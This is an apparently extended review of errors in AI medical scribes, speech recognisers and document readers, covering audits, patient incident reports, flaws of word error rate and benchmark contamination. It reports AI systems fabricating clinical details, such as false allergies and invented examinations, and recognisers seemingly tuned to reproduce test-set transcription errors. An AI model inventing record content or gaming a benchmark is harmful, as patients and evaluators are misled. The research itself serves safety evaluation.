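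A transcript can be unsafe even if nothing in it is fabricated. O'Kane and colleagues found no fabrications from Dragon Medical One, a dictation product for doctors, but its 200 transcripts of clean audio contained 353 errors that changed the clinical meaning without looking wrong, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". The most heavily generative of the ten systems, which used GPT-4o Transcribe to write the first draft and a large language model to correct it, had the fewest errors of this kind, with four.

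## Audits and incident reports from deployed systems

An AI scribe usually works in two stages. A speech recogniser transcribes the consultation, and a large language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. The second stage has to leave most of the conversation out. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products on simulated consultations averaging 13 minutes. At 150 words a minute, that is about 2,000 words of speech, while the notes averaged 444.

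Every word missing from a transcript is an omission that anyone with the recording can count, but a fact missing from a note is an error only if readers had reason to expect it. Someone must therefore decide what the note should contain before counting its omissions. Identifying fabrications doesn't require that decision, because an invented test result is unsupported regardless of the note's purpose.

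Most errors in the notes seem to arise in the second stage, when a language model writes the note from the transcript. Four of the five products supplied transcripts, which contained an average of 13.9 errors per case that could have affected the note. Only about a fifth of these errors, roughly three per case, affected it, while the notes from all five products averaged 16.4 errors. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model partly compensates for mishearings, but it may also leave out the passages that contain them. Medication errors were an exception, since many appeared to start in the transcript.

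### What human reviewers find

In audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. This is the main evidence against the view that generative systems simply replaced omissions with fabrications.

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Doctors in training read the doctor's lines and researchers read the patient's, with a commercial scribe running. The doctors then checked the draft notes, 22 from each of two products, and found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes. Notes from one product had 55 omissions and 3 additions, and notes from the other had 33 omissions and 7 additions.

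The highest share comes from a chatbot rather than a commercial scribe. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts of 14 simulated consultations and asked it to write each note three times. People had made the transcripts, so speech recognition cannot have caused any of the errors. Two experts had listed the facts each note should contain, and raters checked the notes against these lists. Anderson and colleagues later used the same consultations and lists, so the two results are not fully independent.

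The per-note figures in the table are estimates from the published averages.

| Audit | Omissions as a share of errors | Omissions per note | Additions per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 83% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 54% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | 86.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Anderson and colleagues, five products | 76.3% | about 12.5 | about 1.7, including wrong facts |

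A list of some 60 expected facts makes omissions easy to find, because every fact missing from the note counts as one. No equivalent list exists of the false statements a note might contain. This could inflate omissions' share of the errors, but the doctors in Biro's study worked without a list of expected facts and still found mostly omissions. They may even have missed some because, as Biro and colleagues point out, a reviewer has to remember the conversation to notice an omission but can see an addition on the page.

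Additions, or invented details, were only 10.5% of ChatGPT-4's errors, but that amounts to two or three per note. One note called a patient's weight loss intentional, and another described a patient as not taking medication as prescribed, although nobody had said either thing.

In Anderson's test, the only free product made more omissions and more errors of commission (added or wrong content) than any of the four commercial products. It omitted 34.1% of the expected facts and made errors of commission on 6.9%, while the commercial products omitted 13.3–18.7% and made errors of commission on 0.9–1.9%. In the free product's worst error, the doctor had ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but according to the note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. Omissions were involved in nine of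 the 13 errors that the reviewers thought could cause severe harm or death, and two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

### Live consultations, sentences and fixed forms

Omissions and hallucinations were more evenly balanced in a live pilot at a Californian health system. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe drafted for them in July and August 2024. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had included something from the visit by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. These are percentages of notes, so a note with five omissions counts once.

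Hallucinations tended to be more serious than omissions. Doctors gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions. These numbers are small, and the doctors had volunteered for the pilot. They also judged their own consultations from memory, typically about four hours later, so they may have forgotten some of what was missing.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues at Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe, had doctors check AI-written notes and counted errors by sentence. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. These percentages have different denominators, and a consultation normally has many more sentences than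 its note. If a transcript had 200 sentences and the note had 30, these rates would produce about seven omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of about 16 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for the percentages themselves.

False content outnumbered omissions when an AI scribe had a fixed set of details to record. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 details, such as drug names and strengths, it got 36 wrong and left out 10. In one case it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The scribe may have omitted so few details because a fixed list left it less to decide about what to record.

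Fox and colleagues note that video also removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. The scribe left out more details when it had less evidence, which does not fit the idea that a generative system always fills gaps.

### A census of three products

Fox and colleagues found a very different mix of errors in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used language models rather than people to look for errors. They did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that scribes need evaluation. They used none of Composo's products in the study and published their prompts and findings, but withheld the notes and the names of the scribes.

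The consultations were 57 British recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 written by the researchers, including 30 with details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, while Scribes B and C listened to audio and wrote one. One consultation was missing for Scribes A and B, so there were 565 notes in total.

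Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for particular kinds of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 as important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained affected 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%). Because different searches could find the same mistake, the researchers estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

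| Kind of error | Share of findings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23.1% | 143 |
| Addition | 29.3% | 181 |
| Wrong output, such as an incorrect dose | 33.5% | 207 |
| Text that is misplaced or irrelevant | 7.4% | 46 |
| Unclassified | 6.6% | 41 |

Some of the additions closely match the theory of gap-filling. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

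Invented names and sexes accounted for 93 findings across 34 consultations. Only 10 came from Scribe A, although it wrote half the notes. Scribe A worked from text, so the difference fits the idea that poor audio encourages invention, but the products may differ in other ways. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked a detail as unknown, so the findings do not show how often a missing detail led to an invented one. In a clinic, the patient's record might supply the name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

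Other errors occurred where nothing was missing from the audio. In ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C presented the patient's account as the findings of a physical examination. During one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded that the thumb splint had been fitted.

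In 53 of the omissions, all from Scribe A, the note left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. This happened with both of Scribe A's note templates, so Fox and colleagues suspect that the product's format is the cause.

Two doctors checked small samples of the findings. One, who belonged to the research team, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. Between them, they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. The findings are therefore probably real errors, but many of the rejected candidates may be too. Alternatively, doctors may tend to accept any error they are shown.

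### How the review instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the strict instruction by having Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidates from 115 notes again, with the same evidence and settings. This time they told the model to accept any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

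| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The error rate for the same notes can therefore be about a quarter or nearly all, depending on how serious and how certain an error must be to count.

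A strict instruction leads reviewers to reject omissions more often than fabrications. In the full census, the reviewers accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking that the transcript does not support it, but has to judge whether a missing fact mattered. The reviewers also rejected an omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejections that Fox and colleagues examined, although a doctor looking in the section where the fact belonged might have counted it as missing.

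Fox and colleagues attribute their low share of omissions to their method rather than to unusually complete notes. Their figures suggest that the review instruction explains only part of the low share. The lenient instruction raised the share of omissions only from 22.3% to 28.2%. Even if the reviewers had accepted every candidate in the sample, the share would have been 31.1%, far below the 54–86% in the other audits.

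Most of the difference must therefore come from the products or from how the auditors looked for errors. Only one of the eleven targeted searches was for missing facts, while raters with a list of expected facts mainly checked whether any were missing. Language models are also worse at noticing missing content than false content, so the searches may have overlooked many omissions.

The difference between the two studies almost disappears when both results are expressed as the share of notes affected. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the Californian pilot, though a more lenient review would have raised the first figure.

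The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors. The auditors reviewed tests based on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine of the 20 products invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026).

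Those nine products are 45% of the products tested, but the share of notes containing inventions could be lower. If every product invented something in a quarter of its notes, about 44% of products would do so at least once in two notes. A product that invented something in one note out of ten would have an 81% chance of passing both tests, so a clean result is weak evidence that a product is safe.

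### Incident reports

In *Validating Digital Scribes*, Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026) found that none of the studies they reviewed included the patient's perspective. In reports of individual errors, however, the patient is often the one who notices the mistake.

The first widely cited reports came from developers and researchers. In October 2024, the Associated Press published *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, for which Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people who had worked with Whisper. One researcher had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

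These figures are compatible with the aphasia study's finding of fabrications in 1.4% of interview segments, though they sound far worse. An hour of those interviews contained about 330 segments. At 1.4%, four or five would contain fabrications, so nearly every hour-long transcript would have at least one. The developers' counts were informal, and Burke and Schellmann do not say how long the recordings were or how the developers had chosen them.

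The investigation also reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, which erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. Nabla said it was working to reduce fabrications and required clinicians to approve each note. But without the recording, clinicians can check a note only against their memory. Burke and Schellmann wrote that the effect on patients was hard to know because consultations are confidential.

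More recent reports describe individual patients' experiences. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, published in July 2026 by Healthwatch, England's official patient watchdog, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. Several patients noticed errors that staff had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and described the experience as very traumatising, although the error was eventually corrected.

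*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) retells cases from Healthwatch that the Guardian reported on 31 August. In one, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. The third case shows that an omission can have the same effect as a fabrication. The scribe dropped "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, and the patient was wrongly told that the damage was present.

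The cause of a confirmed error can remain unclear. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) retells a case reported by Australia's ABC. After surgery for kidney stones, Rebecca Green read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor. The letter said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

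Green had never taken the drugs. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could say only that the claim appeared to come from an error in dictation or transcription. The scribe may have invented the drug use or mistranscribed something the urologist or Green said.

Fortune (2025) examined an NHS patient's records after an AI tool had processed a medical document. The records described chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, none of which matched the patient's history. They also gave the document's origin as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A misread letterhead is very unlikely to produce such an address, so this is a much clearer case of fabrication than the mushroom example. However, the tool was reading documents,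 not transcribing consultations.

These cases show that false text reaches real records and that clinicians do not always catch it. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many notes the scribes wrote without a similar error or how many errors went unnoticed. Patients may not know that a scribe was involved. In the Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of people who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them. Patients can also spot a false diagnosis in a letter more easily than a missing symptom, so incident reports probably overstate how common fabrication is relative to omission.

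Reports of errors also lack a comparison with the notes doctors write themselves. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners in August 2025, 32% of the 141 scribe users reported that errors occurred often or always, yet 55% rated the notes as better than standard ones. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study of its own product, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

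## What word error rate counts and what it hides

Auditors of AI-written notes have to judge which errors matter before they can count them. Word error rate (WER) needs no such judgement, because every wrong, missing or extra word counts the same. The table shows the result for three made-up transcripts of the ten-word sentence "she has no allergy to penicillin and she feels well", with character error rate (CER) in the last column.

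| Transcript | Word errors | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she has no allergy to penicillin and she" | 2 deletions | 20% | 22% |
| "she has an allergy to aspirin and she feels well" | 2 substitutions | 20% | 18% |
| "she has no allergy to pen sill in and she feels well" | 1 substitution, 2 insertions | 30% | 6% |

Dropping "feels well" loses a minor detail. Writing "an allergy to aspirin" has the same WER, but it gives the patient a false allergy and loses the fact that she can take penicillin. The garbled drug name has the highest WER, although any reader could work it out. Its CER is more sensible, but the missing words still have a higher CER than the false allergy.

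### Rare inventions in a large average

Researchers usually report one WER for a whole test set, which can hide rare fabrications. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 utterances of ten words each and adds an invented eight-word sentence to ten of them. Those 80 extra words, set against 10,000 spoken ones, raise WER by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer could offset the increase by correcting 80 small misspellings elsewhere.

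WER is also a poor guide to which individual clips contain fabrications. On the earnings calls that Barański and colleagues had annotated by ear, the scores of clips with and without fabrications overlapped widely. Some clips with a fabrication had a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one error in sixteen words, while many clips were so short that one wrong word could give a WER of 100%. Only very long insertions, which pushed WER to 200% or more, stood out clearly.

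A system's average WER was also only a rough guide to how often it fabricated text. Canary-1B-Flash had by far the highest WER of the seven recognisers, at 110.5%, but its fabrication rate was slightly below average. It also looped more often than the others, and a few long loops can dominate an average WER. CrisperWhisper had a higher WER than Whisper large-v3 (41.1% against 31.5%) but fabricated text in slightly fewer clips.

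Researchers sometimes cap each recording's WER at 100% to limit the influence of loops. De Oliveira and colleagues did this when they compared recognisers with 20 human listeners on the same clean, noisy and digitally cleaned-up recordings. For a small English version of Whisper, the cap raised the correlation with the listeners' accuracy from 0.32 to 0.82. But with the cap, a page of invented text gets the same score as a blank transcript.

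### When the score favours a guess

WER can also make guessing the better strategy. Suppose a recogniser reaches an unclear moment in a recording. Let q be the probability that someone spoke a word there, and p the probability that the recogniser's best guess is right if they did. Leaving the word out causes one deletion if someone spoke and no error otherwise. Guessing causes a substitution if someone spoke a different word, and an insertion if nobody spoke. The expected numbers of errors are:

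omitting: q

guessing: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

Guessing therefore gives the lower WER when 1 − qp < q, or q(1 + p) > 1.

Suppose a cough covers part of a sentence, with a 95% chance that it hid a word and a 20% chance of guessing that word correctly if it did. Omitting the word adds 0.95 errors on average and guessing adds 0.81, so guessing lowers the expected WER even though the guess will be wrong 81% of the time. If a faint noise has only an even chance of being a word, and the chance of guessing that word correctly is still 20%, omitting it adds 0.5 errors on average and guessing adds 0.9.

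If a guess has a 20% chance of being right when someone spoke (p = 0.2), guessing lowers the expected WER only when the probability that someone spoke (q) is above 0.83. Even a guess that is certain to be right if someone spoke needs q to be above 0.5. Printing "thank you" during silence therefore raises a recogniser's WER. Guessing lowers WER on average where somebody is clearly speaking but the words are hard to make out, which is also where a reader is least likely to notice an invented word.

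Marking a gap with "[unclear]" does not give a recogniser a lower word error rate than leaving the gap blank. The mark counts as a substitution if someone spoke and as an insertion if nobody did, so it always adds one error. A scoring program may strip such marks before it aligns the texts, but the gap is then scored the same as an omission.

This may partly explain why machines can outscore people on noisy speech. De Oliveira and colleagues told listeners to tag incomprehensible speech as unknown, while Parakeet, a transducer, printed its best transcript. On noisy recordings, the listeners got 85.6% of the words right and Parakeet got 95.0%. Parakeet may also have recognised more of the words, and the published scores do not separate the two explanations.

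*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about chatbots. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, admitting uncertainty can never improve a model's expected score. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

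When somebody has certainly spoken, word error rate (WER) works like a test with no penalty for wrong answers. A missing word and a wrong word each count as one error, while a correct word counts as none, so guessing can only help the score. The comparison fails during silence, where any word the system outputs adds an error.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A threshold of 0.9 means a deduction of nine points. Transcript scoring would have to penalize a wrong word ten times as heavily as a missing one to discourage guesses that are less than 90% certain.

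The calculation shows what WER rewards, but it does not prove that the reward causes fabrication. Recognisers such as Whisper learn to predict the next token, not to minimise WER directly. WER can still influence them when developers use it to choose between models, training data and decoding settings.

### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Frieske and Shi tested whether WER indicates how prone a model is to fabricating text. They trained an encoder-decoder on 360 hours of audiobooks. They trained four more versions on the same recordings plus about 34 hours of speech with the wrong transcripts, varying how the speech and transcripts were mismatched. The WERs in the table are averages over four test sets.

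| Mismatched pairs added to training | WER | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | Few fabrications, with or without added noise |
| Repeated recordings with varied texts | 12.2% | Little change in errors when noise was added |
| Varied recordings with varied texts | 13.9% | More fabrications when noise was added |
| Ten mismatched pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% | More loops |
| Varied recordings with repeated texts | 27.4% | Repeated training texts appeared in the output |

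The researchers provoked hallucinations by adding a second of loud random noise to the start of utterances that a model had transcribed well. They counted a new transcript as a hallucination if it had a high word error rate, its meaning was unrelated to the reference, and a separate language model scored it as reasonably fluent. The noise made little difference to the original model but increased hallucinations in the model trained on varied mismatches.

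Noise spread across the whole utterance caused more misheard words but did not have the same effect on hallucinations. This may be because an autoregressive decoder builds on its early mistakes, but Frieske and Shi did not test that explanation.

The researchers conclude that WER cannot separate models that hallucinate from those that do not. Their results support the weaker claim that WER does not show how a model fails. The model trained on varied mismatches made 22% more errors than the original, so WER gave some warning. But the model prone to loops had an even higher WER, and the scores did not show that the two models failed in different ways. The published WERs are also for models trained with about 8% mismatched data, whereas the clearest error patterns appeared after the researchers doubled that amount.

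The perturbation test needs adjusting for each kind of recording. The noise that provoked hallucinations on clean audiobooks was too weak to do so on Common Voice, where volunteers' recordings are already noisy.

The experiment also provides direct evidence that mismatched captions can create stock phrases, as the wording of Whisper's inventions had suggested. When the model trained on varied recordings with repeated texts hallucinated, it mostly repeated those texts. Hallucinations made up about 8% of its output, compared with 1–2% for the other models, and in this case they were severe enough to more than double WER.

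### Accurate pages with invented names

Systems that read documents show a similar gap between accuracy and reliability. *When Low CER is Not Enough* compares 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The pages, mostly typewritten, come from degraded microfilm. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive, so names and dates matter a great deal. The table shows five of the systems.

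| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode (general VLM) | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR (specialised VLM) | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| Qianfan-OCR (specialised VLM) | 4.45% | 23.75% | 12.77% |
| docTR (traditional) | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, the VLMs were clearly better. Qwen's median CER was less than a third of docTR's, but its mean was higher because it failed badly on a few pages. For example, a system with a CER of 2% on nine pages out of ten and 94% on the tenth would have a mean of about 11%. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page, and others began repeating output in a loop, often at long rows of dots.

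The researchers write that VLMs consistently outperformed traditional systems, but that depends on which average is used. They ran Qwen in two modes, which makes 14 sets of VLM results. Twelve of these had a lower median CER than docTR, but only five had a lower mean CER.

Large failures show up in the mean error rate, but errors that change the meaning can be too small to notice there. Some vision-language models also added people to lists of names, replaced one person's name with another's, or changed one country to another. Most substitutions that changed the meaning occurred where the print was clearly legible. If a system turns "Pérez" into "Gómez" on a page of 2,000 characters, the record names a different person, but the three wrong letters raise the character error rate by only 0.15 percentage points.

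The researchers also looked at a part of one page with no recoverable text. Where the prompt could be changed, they told the VLMs not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Most of the VLMs they show still produced plausible words there. The words differed from model to model, which suggests they came from each model's language prior and not from faint traces on the page.

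These examples show that a low CER does not guarantee correct names. Traditional systems can also misread names, and the study did not count how often each kind of error occurred. It therefore does not establish whether Qwen or docTR would more often mislead someone searching the archive for a particular person.

### Scores that try to measure meaning or fabrication

One response is to give different errors different weights. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, introduce a set of scores called SHALLOW, which compares a transcript with its reference in four ways. It scores wrong words, differences in sound, faulty grammar and changes in meaning, and does not combine them into one number. The lexical score, for wrong words, is normally:

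0.5 × insertion rate + 0.3 × substitution rate + 0.2 × deletion rate

Insertions have the highest weight because they usually have the least basis in the audio. The insertion rate is a share of the words in the output, while the substitution and deletion rates are shares of the words in the reference.

These weights reduce the reward for guessing. When somebody has certainly spoken, a guess improves the lexical score only if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. In the cough example, with q at 0.95 and p at 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.19 for omitting the word and about 0.25 for guessing, ignoring the small difference in how the rates are calculated. Omitting the word therefore scores better with these weights, whereas guessing scored better under WER.

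But the weights don't separate inventions from spelling mistakes. Of the three penicillin transcripts, the omission gets a lexical score of 4 out of 100, the false allergy 6 and the harmless garble 11. SHALLOW's semantic score is meant to correct this. A quarter of that score comes from comparing runs of one to three words, and the rest from comparing whole sentences. Part of the sentence comparison uses a language model to classify whether the transcript contradicts the reference.

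The researchers tried SHALLOW on medical phrases transcribed by Microsoft's Phi-4. Higher scores mean worse errors.

| Reference | Transcript | WER | Lexical score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i can not rotate my neck" | "i can rotate my neck" | 17% | 3.3 | 60.8 |
| "i feel like the room is spinning" | "i feel like the room is empty" | 14% | 4.3 | 56.8 |
| "i feel lightheaded" | "i feel light headed" | 67% | 22.5 | 8.5 |

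Here the semantic score ranks the errors far better than WER. The most dangerous of the three errors, which reverses the neck symptom, is an omission, so a measure that counted only invented text would miss it.

The semantic score is less suited to additions that leave the real sentence intact. In one of the researchers' test examples, a sentence about people playing chess outside gains the words "with magical stones". That addition scores 29, while changing "painted the fence" to "destroyed the fence" scores 66. The added words are fabricated, but the transcript keeps everything the speaker said, so its overall meaning stays close to the reference.

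Koudounas and colleagues ran 12 recognisers on ten collections of speech. When WER was between 10% and 30%, the correlations between the four scores were above 0.8. At a WER of 90%, the correlation between the lexical and semantic scores was below −0.45. The extra scores therefore add the most information when transcripts are poor, although they can still reveal individual dangerous errors in accurate ones.

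SHALLOW does not settle whether generative systems fabricate more than older designs. HuBERT, a CTC model, had an average lexical score of 14.6, compared with 6.7 for Whisper large-v3. SHALLOW calls this a score for "lexical fabrications", but it also counts the misspellings and fragments that CTC models often produce. The hallucination error rate that Atwany and colleagues used does not rely on fixed weights, but it depends on a language model's judgement of each clip.

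Other semantic scores rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence. *HATS* (2026) describes three. EmbER is a version of WER that penalizes a substitution less if the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. SemDist compares the embeddings of whole sentences. BERTScore compares each word of the transcript, in context, with each word of the reference.

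*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with people's judgements of English transcripts. WER agreed least with those judgements, and the best versions of SemDist agreed most. No single language model gave the best results in every setting, so anyone using these scores has to choose a model and report which one they used.

A score can agree with readers' overall impressions and still be poor at finding fabrications. On the earnings calls, BERTScore was usually lower for clips with fabrications than for clips without them, but the two groups overlapped substantially between 0.80 and 0.95. Scores based on similarity of meaning may also penalize the errors in the Uruguayan archive too little. Replacing one surname or country with another keeps the general sense of the sentence, and the two names may have similar embeddings.

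Publishing insertions, deletions and substitutions separately is simpler, because every program that calculates WER already counts them. In IBM's comparison of three recognisers on one encoder, the separate counts showed that two systems with almost identical WERs made different kinds of error. But the insertion count misses fabrications that replace real speech, and it includes harmless splits such as "light headed" for "lightheaded". On the earnings calls, the insertion rate distinguished clips with fabrications from those without about as well as WER did.

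*When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests marking the names, dates and other key facts in a document and checking whether the transcription preserves each one. This check would catch the change from "Pérez" to "Gómez" and ignore most spelling mistakes. But someone has to choose and mark the facts in every test document, and checking those facts alone would not reveal a name that the system added.

### What WER still does well

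Many of WER's critics still use it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) keeps WER so its results can be compared with earlier ones, and adds two semantic scores. It also warns that these scores have had little validation on dysarthric speech, where even the reference transcript may contain unusual wording.

WER needs no second model, and anyone with the same transcripts, references and text-cleaning rules will get the same number. Those rules affect the score. When de Oliveira and colleagues kept punctuation in the comparison, two CTC models that don't output punctuation lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. But researchers can publish their rules, whereas a score based on a commercial language model may change when the company updates the model.

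Long fabrications also raise WER sharply in the recordings where they occur, which is how Koenecke's team first noticed the invented text in Whisper's transcripts. Such cases are much easier to find when researchers publish the full range of scores instead of only an average.

WER also penalizes a system that avoids fabrication by outputting nothing. The Whisper model whose whole decoder was trained on non-speech would look nearly perfect if judged only on fabrications, but its WER on speech is 100%.

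WER can also reflect how hard speech is for people to recognise. In the listening experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues averaged the scores for each type of processing and capped Whisper's worst failures. The Whisper models' accuracy then correlated with the listeners' accuracy at 0.97 to 0.99. This supports using WER to compare the clarity of recordings, but it gives little indication of whether the remaining errors would mislead a reader.

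### When the reference is wrong

All these scores depend on a correct reference transcript. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches that developers often use to compare recognisers. They flagged a reference as wrong when four recognisers all disagreed with it in the same way. By this method, 40% of the English test clips and about 3% of the words had reference errors. In a subset that people had checked by hand, they had also corrected 93% of the flagged errors.

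The reference transcripts often omit "thank you" before "Mr President", for example. A recogniser that correctly transcribes the whole phrase is marked as making two insertion errors, while one that omits "thank you" gets a perfect score. With a 3% error rate in the references, a recogniser can achieve a word error rate below 3% only by reproducing some of their mistakes.

Of the 11 recognisers the researchers tested, the six with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli (5.4–5.8%) repeated 18–30% of the flagged errors. The other five had WERs of at least 6.5% and repeated no more than 10%. Repeating 30% of the errors instead of 10% lowers WER by about 0.6 points, close to the 0.7-point gap between the two groups. Part of the first group's apparent lead may therefore come from repeating these errors.

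The models could usually identify the right words. When the researchers added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip, five of the six models mostly stopped repeating the errors. Adding another VoxPopuli clip had no such effect. The models seem to have learned to recognise the sound of the test recordings and reproduce their transcribers' habits. The researchers could not tell whether this came from leaked test data, memorisation or the way developers selected their models.

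Semantic scores have the same problem, because they compare the output with the same reference. Koudounas and colleagues included VoxPopuli in their evaluation of SHALLOW. A recogniser that correctly wrote "role" where the reference wrongly had "position" would lose points for a wrong word and possibly for changing the meaning.

Lebryk and colleagues also silenced spoken numbers in recordings whose reference transcripts were correct. In one example, they removed the sound of "50" from "50 international US experts". A faithful recogniser should leave the number out or mark a gap. On LibriSpeech audiobooks, the models that filled in missing numbers most often printed the exact number about 40% of the time.

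Context can sometimes reveal a missing number, but it does not fully explain these results. For several models, the recording raised the probability of the missing number when the voice came from the test set, but had almost no such effect when an unfamiliar synthetic voice read the same sentence. Nothing in the silenced audio supports the number, so printing it is a fabrication, but WER counts it as a correct word.

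## Detecting and preventing fabrication

A program that checks only the transcript will miss a number that a recogniser inserted where speech had been silenced, because "50 international US experts" is a normal phrase. Finding the error requires comparing the transcript with the recording.

Checks for fabrication differ mainly in what they require besides the output. Some require a correct transcript, so developers can use them to test a system but not to monitor it, since anyone who had a correct transcript would not need the recogniser. Others require only the source (the recording or page) or the internal states the recogniser produces while processing it. The least demanding checks use the output alone and look for signs such as repetition, stock phrases or unlikely wording.

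Checks that examine only the transcript can catch repeated loops, but they are poor at detecting fluent fabrications. When a decoder relies on its learned language patterns rather than the audio, it produces probable wording. A program that searches for improbable wording will therefore accept the fabrication, and may flag a correct but unusual drug name.

### Detectors on real speech

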